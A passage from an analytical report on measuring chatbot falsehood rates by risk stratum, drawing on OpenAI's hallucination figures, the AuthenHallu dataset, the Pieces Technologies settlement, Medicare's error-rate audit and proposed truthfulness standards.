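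OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports larger gains over GPT-5.3 Instant, with 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. Combining the two high-stakes results with web access would suggest a total reduction of about 65%. But the first announcement doesn't say whether its rate counts claims or responses, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompts stayed the same, so the combined figure could be wrong.

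A relative reduction also doesn't show how common errors are. A 52.5% reduction could take the error rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. The GPT-5.5 Instant system card plots the actual error rates, but as noted earlier, those rates don't reflect how common errors are in production.

Pooling the domains hides which of them improved. In the invented example, medicine, finance and law together contribute 1.44 percentage points to the aggregate, and a 52.5% reduction would lower this to 0.68. If all the medical and financial answers became correct, the legal falsehood rate could rise from 20% to 22.8% and the pool would still have 52.5% fewer false answers. A change this lopsided is unlikely, but a lawyer reading the pooled result cannot rule out a smaller one.

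The fact-heavy set comes closest to a stratum, because OpenAI describes its prompts as representative of fact-heavy conversations in production. If such conversations made up 30% of traffic and 5% of the responses in them were false, they would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate of false responses. To estimate that overall rate, an auditor would need the real share of traffic that is fact-heavy and a separate sample of all other conversations.

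Flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is, because they come from cases where an earlier model failed. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of all queries, but only half of the queries they get wrong are the same. On the queries the old model gets wrong, the new model makes half as many errors, even though the two are equally accurate overall. If OpenAI's flagged conversations came partly from the earlier model in the comparison, this bias could explain some of the improvement. The bias would be smaller if they came from much older models.

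Users can also flag only the errors they notice. People often ask a chatbot about a drug interaction or a filing deadline because they don't know the answer, so false medical and legal answers may be underrepresented among flagged errors.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. The second measure shows whether known mistakes persist, but a model could stop repeating old errors while making new ones. Neither measure gives a rate for medicine, law or finance.

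### A public sample of real conversations

Ren and colleagues built a public dataset, AuthenHallu, from their sorted conversations. It contains 400 conversations, each with two query-response pairs. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 pairs (31.4%).

This rate is higher than a falsehood rate would be, because Ren and colleagues also counted answers that conflicted with the user's request or with the conversation. In one case, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug instead. Only 157 of the 251 hallucinations, or 19.6% of all pairs, conflicted with known facts.

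The models are also old. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced almost 46% of the conversations, while GPT-4 produced 1.25%, or five conversations. The result is weak evidence about current chatbots, but the dataset is useful for studying how to sample and grade real conversations.

Ren and colleagues used proportional allocation to divide the 400 conversations among the groups, but within each group they took the conversations nearest to the centre of the cluster instead of drawing them at random. These are the group's most typical queries, and models may answer them more or less accurately than unusual ones. A confidence interval can't account for this difference.

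The dataset includes rates for 24 topics, but the published table does not give the number of pairs in each. The average is about 33 pairs per topic. The percentages limit the possible counts. For example, 28.13% matches 9 out of 32 or an equivalent fraction such as 18 out of 64. The next table gives the smallest number of pairs that fits each rate and the 95% Wilson interval for that number.

| Topic | Hallucination rate | Smallest count that fits | Interval for that count |
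|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60.0% | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Dates, time and calendars | 60.0% | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Medicine and health | 36.4% | 4 of 11 | 15% to 65% |
| Finance and investment | 28.1% | 9 of 32 | 16% to 45% |
| Emails and business writing | 17.1% | 7 of 41 | 9% to 31% |
| Casual conversation and greetings | 14.3% | 1 of 7 | 3% to 51% |

The real counts may be larger, which would make the intervals narrower. But even with 30 pairs, close to the average topic size, 18 hallucinations would give maths an interval of 42% to 75%. The two topics at 60% are the highest of 24, so chance probably exaggerates their rates. These models appear to have made more errors with numbers and dates than in business emails, but we can't tell from the data whether they did worse in medicine than in finance.

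The group with law in its name had a rate of 0%, as did five other groups, most of them for greetings, jokes or tests of the chatbot. Judging by the typical words in the law group, its result is probably not about legal advice, so it does not show that the models were reliable in law.

The labels have limits too. Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was moderate (0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them labelled the other 200 alone. All three had degrees in computing-related fields, so they might have accepted medical answers that a doctor would reject.

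### What outsiders can't check

When a developer owns both the conversations and the grader, outsiders see only the share of answers that the grader flags. That share depends on three unknown quantities:

m = c p + f(1 − p)

Here m is the flagged share, p is the falsehood rate, c is the share of false answers that the grader catches, and f is the share of true answers that it wrongly flags. If 5% of legal answers are flagged, the falsehood rate could be 5% with a perfect grader, 10% with one that misses half of the false answers but flags no true ones, or about 3% with one that catches all the false answers but wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of m but wouldn't show which of these rates is correct.

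If the grader misses more false answers in law than in medicine, the published figures could make the two domains look equally safe when law is worse.

AuthenHallu shows how far graders can differ on the same answers. Ren and colleagues asked six language models to find the hallucinations without examples or outside sources. Based on the published accuracy figures, Mistral-7B flagged about 14% of the pairs and Gemma-3-27B about 42%, while human graders flagged 31.4%. Changing only the grader could therefore triple the reported rate.

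Qwen-3-32B flagged 32% of pairs as hallucinations, almost the same share as the human annotators. But it missed 89 of the 251 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 94 other pairs, so its errors nearly cancelled out. They might not cancel out within a single domain, and a grader that matches people on the overall rate could still badly misjudge the rate in law or medicine.

Combining several graders doesn't necessarily help. Ren and colleagues tried majority votes among three and five models, and none did better overall than the best single model. They suggest that the models tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's grader can search the web, so it should do better than these models on many questions, but its measured accuracy in each domain would be much stronger evidence than this expectation.

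Private prompts also make mistakes in the test harder to find. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation. HealthBench is public, so an outsider with access to the model could have run it and noticed a discrepancy. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the evaluation on flagged conversations, because those conversations are private.

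None of this shows that OpenAI's results are wrong. The company has published unfavourable ones, including the decline in emergency triage and the rise in invented answers about missing images. It also has access to current traffic, which a public collection from 2023 can't replace. But readers have to trust its choice of prompts and its grader, and both could affect the results for one domain more than another.

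Even with full access, counting errors in real conversations wouldn't explain why one domain has a higher rate. Legal answers might be false more often because models have learned less about law, or because users ask for more citations or leave out important facts. An auditor could separate these causes by giving models controlled versions of the same question.

An outside expert could settle the question about the grader by checking a random sample of answers from each domain, including answers the grader had passed. The expert would need to see the conversations, which can contain private medical or legal details. Removing those details protects the user but can make the answer impossible to judge. For example, whether a dose is safe may depend on the person's age, weight and other medicines.

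## Rules and public audits: setting risk levels and reporting by stratum

An auditor who stratifies by risk level needs a rule for deciding how much harm a false answer to each query could do. Search engine companies and lawmakers have written such rules for other purposes, and auditors can borrow from them.

### Ways to grade risk

Google pays people to rate its search results, and its guidelines for these raters single out topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life". On these topics, a bad page could seriously affect someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. The guidelines divide them into four subcategories: health or safety; financial security; government and society; and other topics that meet the definition.

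Google treats the category as a matter of degree. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong in it and music award winners don't, while weather forecasts and advice on how often to replace a toothbrush are borderline. A rater can decide by asking whether a careful person would look for an expert and whether even a small mistake could do harm. An auditor could turn these examples into three risk levels, though graders would probably disagree most about the middle one.

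The EU AI Act grades AI systems by their intended use, not by the subject of each query. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets into a school and helping judges research the law.

A third approach grades each query by the worst harm a false answer could plausibly do. This is the closest to the definition of risk level given at the start.

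The three approaches can give the same query three different grades. Suppose a recruiter asks an application-sorting program which of 40 applicants speak Portuguese. The grade by subject would be low, because the question is about languages. The grade by use would be high, because the program helps decide who gets an interview. The grade by severity might be medium, because a false answer could keep someone from getting a job but wouldn't injure anyone.

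Grading by use works well for deciding which products need an audit, but it gives every query to a product the same grade, so it can't divide one chatbot's traffic into strata. It can also miss dangerous queries. A general-purpose chatbot is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the earlier question about taking a sleeping pill with cold tablets would not be graded high-risk.

Grading by severity would catch that question, but someone has to judge each query. An auditor could reduce this work by starting with a grade based on the query's subject and raising it whenever the query is about something on a written list, such as a dose, a legal deadline or an emergency. Two people could then grade the same few hundred queries to see how often they agree.

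Like any stratum, the risk level has to be assigned from the query alone, but an auditor can still report how serious the errors were. One company's advertised rate of serious errors led to a dispute with the state of Texas.

### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for the staff treating them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for all the company's clients.

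Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000. These limits are equal, so the figures alone don't show how a critical error differs from a severe one.

On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, the state considered the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have broken Texas's law against deceptive trade practices.

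Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement concerned only that rate, and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces also pointed out that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if the company asks.

Under its settlement with Texas, Pieces must clearly disclose how it defines the metrics it uses in advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims.

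A good definition would need to specify whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If the rate is one severe error in 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54 severe errors. If it is one in 100,000 statements and each summary contains 20 statements, about 1,080 summaries would contain a severe error. The definition would also need to specify what makes an error severe and who decides.

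By the method used earlier for samples with no errors, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, this would take a clinician 25,000 hours. A company could instead count only the errors that an automated grader or hospital staff notice, but if they notice one in ten, the true rate would be ten times the reported rate.

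An accurate overall rate could still hide a high rate of severe errors in one department. Suppose 0.5% of the summaries concern transplant patients and all the severe errors occur there. An overall rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries would then mean one in 500 for those patients. Definitions and an auditor's confirmation of the overall rate would not reveal this, so a hospital would have to ask for each department's rate.

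The settlement is evidence that a state can challenge an advertised hallucination rate under ordinary consumer law. It doesn't establish the software's true error rate, because the company never accepted the state's allegation that the advertised rate was inaccurate.

### Medicare's annual audit

The US government publishes error rates by stratum for Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The rates come from Comprehensive Error Rate Testing, an audit by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) of the part of Medicare that pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers for each service.

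The first audits, from 1996 to 2002, checked about 6,000 claims for payment a year. That was enough to estimate a national rate but not separate rates by type of service. The sample grew when CMS took over the audits in 2003 and is now about 37,500 claims a year.

CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes how the agency draws a random sample from each of four types of claim and requests the medical records behind every sampled claim. Nurses, doctors and specialists in billing codes then check whether each payment followed Medicare's rules. An improper payment can be too high, too low or one that Medicare should not have made at all.

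CMS divides each type of claim into smaller strata. According to its *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), three of the four types have about 100 strata each, based on the service. The fourth, which covers institutions such as nursing homes and hospices, has fewer than 20, based on the type of bill. In some areas with high spending and uneven error rates, CMS divides the strata again by scoring how providers bill, so that it samples enough claims from providers likely to bill improperly. Evaluators of language models can similarly use an automated grader's scores to choose which answers people check.

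To get from the sample to a national rate, CMS first gives each sampled claim a weight of N_k/n_k, where N_k is the number of claims in stratum k and n_k is the number sampled. It uses these weights to estimate the improper share of the money in each group of claims whose total payments it knows. The national rate is then:

R = Σ T_i r_i / Σ T_i

Here T_i is the known total paid in group i, and r_i is the estimated improper share. This is the same weighted average as the aggregate falsehood rate, with shares of money in place of shares of traffic.

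The latest national improper payment rate is 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, for fiscal year 2026, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). The rate for 2025 was 6.55%. The next table gives the 2025 results by type of claim, calculated from CMS's figures. These results exclude a small adjustment for hospital claims that can be rebilled another way, so the overall rate is 6.8% instead of 6.55%. The last column leaves out payments counted as improper because records were missing or insufficient.

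| Type of claim, 2025 | Claims reviewed | Share of payments | Improper share | 95% interval | Improper for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatient | 8,750 | 27% | 3.9% | 3.5% to 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Other institutions and outpatient care | 8,651 | 45% | 6.7% | 5.5% to 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Doctors, laboratories and similar services | 11,600 | 26% | 8.4% | 7.6% to 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 8,650 | 2% | 24.1% | 16.7% to 31.6% | 4.0% |
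| All | 37,651 | 100% | 6.8% | 6.1% to 7.4% | 2.5% |

Medical equipment plays about the same role in this audit as law does in the invented example. It accounts for 2% of payments and has by far the highest rate, but leaving it out would lower the overall rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. CMS reviewed 8,650 medical equipment claims, 23% of the sample. Sampling in proportion to payments would have included only about 800.

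Some individual services have much higher rates:

- 74.1% of payments for urological supplies were improper, with an interval of 53.9% to 94.3%.
- For diabetic shoes, the rate was 52.8%.
- For a group of heart procedures that doctors perform through a blood vessel, it was 37.8%.
- For chiropractic care, it was 30.4%.

The heart procedures belong to hospital inpatient care, which has the lowest rate of the four types, so a reader who saw only those four rates would have no reason to suspect these procedures. Without urological supplies, the rate for medical equipment would fall from 24.1% to about 17%.

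### Small samples and unequal amounts

CMS publishes a separate rate for a service only if the sample contains at least 30 lines, which are the individual items on a claim. It combines services with fewer lines into one group. This rule excludes the least reliable rates, but it doesn't correct the intervals. Reviewers found no improper payments in 51 home health and hospice claims from North Carolina. The published 95% interval is 0.0% to 0.0%. For Ohio, with 77 claims, the interval is −1.4% to 7.2%.

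These are the faults of the Wald interval described earlier. With no errors in a simple random sample of 51 claims, the share of claims with an error could still be as high as 5.7%. The upper limit for the share of money in error could be higher, because a few large claims might account for much of the spending.

Unequal amounts can also make the rate from a large sample imprecise. If every equipment claim counted equally, a rate of 24.1% from 8,650 claims would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The published margin is about 7.5 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 127 claims. This is probably because some sampled claims represent far more money than others.

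An auditor who weights falsehoods by harm would face the same problem. If a few answers within a stratum counted 100 times as much as the rest, the estimate would depend heavily on whether those few were true. The auditor can avoid this by giving all answers in a stratum the same harm weight, which is easier if the most dangerous queries have their own stratum.

An error rate can be higher or lower when it is measured by money instead of by claims. Among the sampled claims for inpatient care in nursing facilities, 36.0% contained an error, but 12.1% of the money was improper. Many of those errors affected only part of a payment. For urological supplies, 39.5% of the sampled lines contained an error, but 74.1% of the money was improper. The percentages of claims and lines are simple counts from the sample, so part of each gap could come from the weights used in the money figures. A report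 on falsehoods that gave both a count and a harm-weighted figure could show similar differences.

### Where the comparison with falsehoods fails

Medicare counts a payment as improper if the records don't show that it was proper. A claim counts as an error if the provider sends no records within the time limit, which was 75 days and is 60 from the 2026 report onwards. Missing and insufficient records together accounted for 65% of improper payments in 2025. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the total includes payments with too little information to judge whether they were proper.

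This would be a poor rule for a falsehood audit, because an answer without a source may still be true. Counting it as false would measure how well a model cites its sources. The last column of the table shows how much the rule matters. Without the record failures, the overall rate falls from 6.8% to 2.5%. The rate for medical equipment falls from more than six times the hospital inpatient rate to about one and a half times. Doctors and laboratories go from the second-highest rate to the lowest.

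Some of the undocumented payments were probably wrong, so the lower figures understate the true rates. Together, the two sets of figures give a range, and a falsehood audit can also give one by reporting undecided answers separately.

CMS also has information that a chatbot auditor lacks. It knows how much Medicare paid in total, and billing codes show which service each claim was for. A chatbot auditor has to estimate the traffic shares and rely on a classifier to sort queries. Records also show the amount of an improper payment, while the auditor usually has to guess the harm from a false answer.

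The Medicare reviewers work from written rules on coverage and billing, but graders have no equivalent for a question about current events or a disputed medical treatment. Providers can appeal a finding, and CMS includes the final decisions in its rate. Developers could have a similar right to challenge grades, but they would appeal only findings of falsehood, so the auditor would also need to recheck some answers graded as true.

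The audit is also slow. The 2026 rate covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025, and CMS announced it in November 2026. CMS's *CERT Reports* dates the release of the detailed 2025 tables to 24 January 2026, about 19 months after the end of the period they cover. By then, a developer could have replaced the audited model more than once. An audit of a chatbot would need a shorter cycle, perhaps with a smaller sample each month and results for rare domains combined over several months.

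CMS warns that its improper payment rate isn't a "fraud rate", since a payment can break the rules without any intent to deceive. A falsehood rate has the same limitation, because a model can make a false statement without doing anything that resembles lying. Anyone proposing to regulate what AI systems say therefore has to decide whether to measure false statements or only those that resemble lies.

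### Standards for truthful AI

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses truthfulness as its standard, meaning that what a system says is true, rather than honesty, meaning that the system says only what it believes. Truthfulness can be checked by comparing a statement with the world, without the theory of what an AI system believes that checking honesty requires. An honesty standard could also reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

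No system can avoid every falsehood, so "Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The minimum standard could rise as systems improve.

Evans and colleagues also considered a standard based on stakes, which would prohibit only falsehoods that cause damage. They set it aside because an evaluator would have to trace what happened after the statement, which is difficult and expensive. The standard would also miss people harmed indirectly and people who never realised they had been deceived. They acknowledge that more complex standards might eventually consider harm.

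This is a good argument against waiting for damage to occur, but it doesn't rule out risk levels. An auditor can grade a query about a drug dose as high-risk before the model answers it. The grade is still a judgement, but it doesn't require investigating what each user did next.

The proposed standards could apply to some or all AI systems. Evans and colleagues describe how developers, users and evaluators would interact within "a domain with truthfulness standards". A regulator could therefore start with medicine and exempt small talk. It could also accept a 2% chance of error for a film's release date but not for a drug dose.

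A negligence standard can be lenient in domains where users need protection. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's legal answers are false, but other systems of the time could have recognised only a quarter of these as doubtful. The rate of negligent falsehoods would be 5%, and the developer might fairly claim to meet the standard, but users would still get a false answer one time in five. A report should therefore give the falsehood rate in each stratum even if the legal test is negligence.

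Evans and colleagues suggest two kinds of institution to enforce the standards. Adjudication bodies would judge individual statements that someone had challenged, while certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. Only certification bodies could produce a falsehood rate, because challenged statements, like the flagged conversations discussed earlier, include only the errors that someone noticed. A certifier would need random samples from each stratum.

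A critic could object that a certifier measures only whether its experts find a statement credible and its sources agree with it, not whether the statement is true. Evans and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody fully knows what is true, that any mechanism would make mistakes, and that political interests could capture it for censorship or propaganda. In response, they suggest targeting egregious untruths, allowing AI systems to propose unconventional views, and not tying decisions too closely to precedent.

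The objection is stronger in some domains than in others. Two honest certifiers would nearly always agree on whether a court case exists, because that is easy to check, but they might often disagree about who was responsible for a recent war. Suppose a certifier in the invented example wrongly marks 10% of true answers about current events as false. The measured rate for that domain would rise from 4% to 13.6%, and the aggregate from 2.74% to about 4.2%. The easiest way for the developer to get back under a 3% ceiling might be to train the model to agree with the certifier.

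Reporting by stratum makes this kind of bias easier to notice, because the rate for current events would jump while the others stayed the same. A second panel of experts with different political views could then grade the same answers. If the panels disagreed far more often about current events than about medicine, readers would know to trust the current events rate less.

### Legal duties to report by group

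The EU AI Act imposes some duties of this kind. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems will have to state their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for.

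These are groups of people rather than subjects, so a provider could report accuracy for younger and older users without reporting a separate rate for legal questions. The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy may go further. If a provider knew that half of its system's case citations were false, it would be hard to deny that a request for citations is such a circumstance. But these articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they would cover a tool for judges and not a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same questions.

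American rules on government payments are more specific about statistics. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires agencies to estimate improper payments in programmes that are susceptible to them and report the results to Congress and the public. Under government guidance, the estimates should have a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. A precision target for the total doesn't guarantee a useful rate for a small stratum. Medicare's overall rate easily meets the target, but the rate for medical equipment, with a margin of 7.5 points, would not.

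Another American law, the Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015, led to a reporting rule that falsehood audits could copy. CMS must list the services on its physician fee schedule that have a fee above $250 and an improper payment rate above 20%. The 2025 list has two entries, a monthly payment for dialysis patients with an improper payment rate of 22.8% and a type of radiotherapy with a rate of 21.4%.

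A similar rule for chatbots could require developers to list every stratum in which a false answer could do serious harm and the falsehood rate is above 10%. In the invented example, law would be listed no matter how little it added to the aggregate rate. Developers would only have to list these strata, and the system wouldn't pass or fail, so a mistaken listing would do less damage than a mistaken ban.

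Chance would still affect which strata are listed. The 95% interval for the radiotherapy rate is 9.8% to 33.0%, so the true rate could be well below the 20% threshold. A developer could also keep a stratum off the list by merging it with a safer one or by sampling it too thinly to publish a rate. Such a rule would need fixed strata and a minimum sample size.

### What an adequate report contains

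The next table shows what a good report on the invented example would look like. It assumes that the auditor checked at least 150 answers in each domain and allocated the rest by Neyman's rule. The error counts are also invented, and are close to what the true rates would produce. The two indented rows split the legal answers by type of request.

| Stratum (invented example) | What it includes | Share of traffic | Answers audited | False answers | Falsehood rate | 95% interval |
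|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | Everything not listed below | 70% | 387 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.6% |
| Current events | Public events of the past year | 15% | 163 | 7 | 4.3% | 2.1% to 8.6% |
| Medicine | Symptoms, treatment, drugs and poisons | 6% | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 4.6% to 13.5% |
| Finance | Saving, borrowing, investment and tax | 6% | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 3.2% to 11.0% |
| Law | Rights, duties, procedures and cases, except tax | 3% | 150 | 30 | 20.0% | 14.4% to 27.1% |
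| – Simple lookups | Deadlines, definitions and similar facts | 2% | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| – Case citations | Requests for cases on a point of law | 1% | 50 | 25 | 50.0% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| Aggregate | All queries, weighted by traffic | 100% | 1,000 | 62 | 2.8% | 2.0% to 3.9% |

The strata have Wilson intervals, and the aggregate interval uses Yan and Su's stratified method. The unweighted rate of 6.2% (62 of 1,000) doesn't estimate the rate in real traffic.

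This audit can't show whether the system meets a 3% ceiling, since the aggregate interval includes 3%, but it shows that the legal rate is above 10%. The observed rates for medicine and finance are below 10%, but their intervals extend above it, so the report shouldn't state that either domain meets a 10% limit.

The definitions need a rule for queries that fit more than one stratum. Here, tax questions always go to finance, and a question about a drug approved last month could go to medicine because false medical answers could do more harm. The auditor should publish these rules before drawing the sample, along with any planned divisions, such as lookups and citations.

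The report should also give the source of the traffic shares. In this example, a classifier sorted 10,000 queries drawn at random from the month of the audit, and the auditor used the same classifier to form the strata. People then recorded the true domain of every sampled query so readers can see how often the classifier was wrong.

A note on grading should give the unit, here the response, and define a material false statement. It should also state who graded each domain and how often a second grader agreed. If an automated grader was used, the report should also give its rates of missed errors and false alarms in each domain.

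Undecided answers and refusals each need their own count. Suppose the lawyers couldn't settle 6 of the 120 legal answers that the table treats as true. The falsehood rate in the legal sample would be 20% if all six were true and 24% if all six were false.

The report should identify the model version, the dates on which it answered, and its settings, such as whether it could search the web, so that a later audit can repeat the design.
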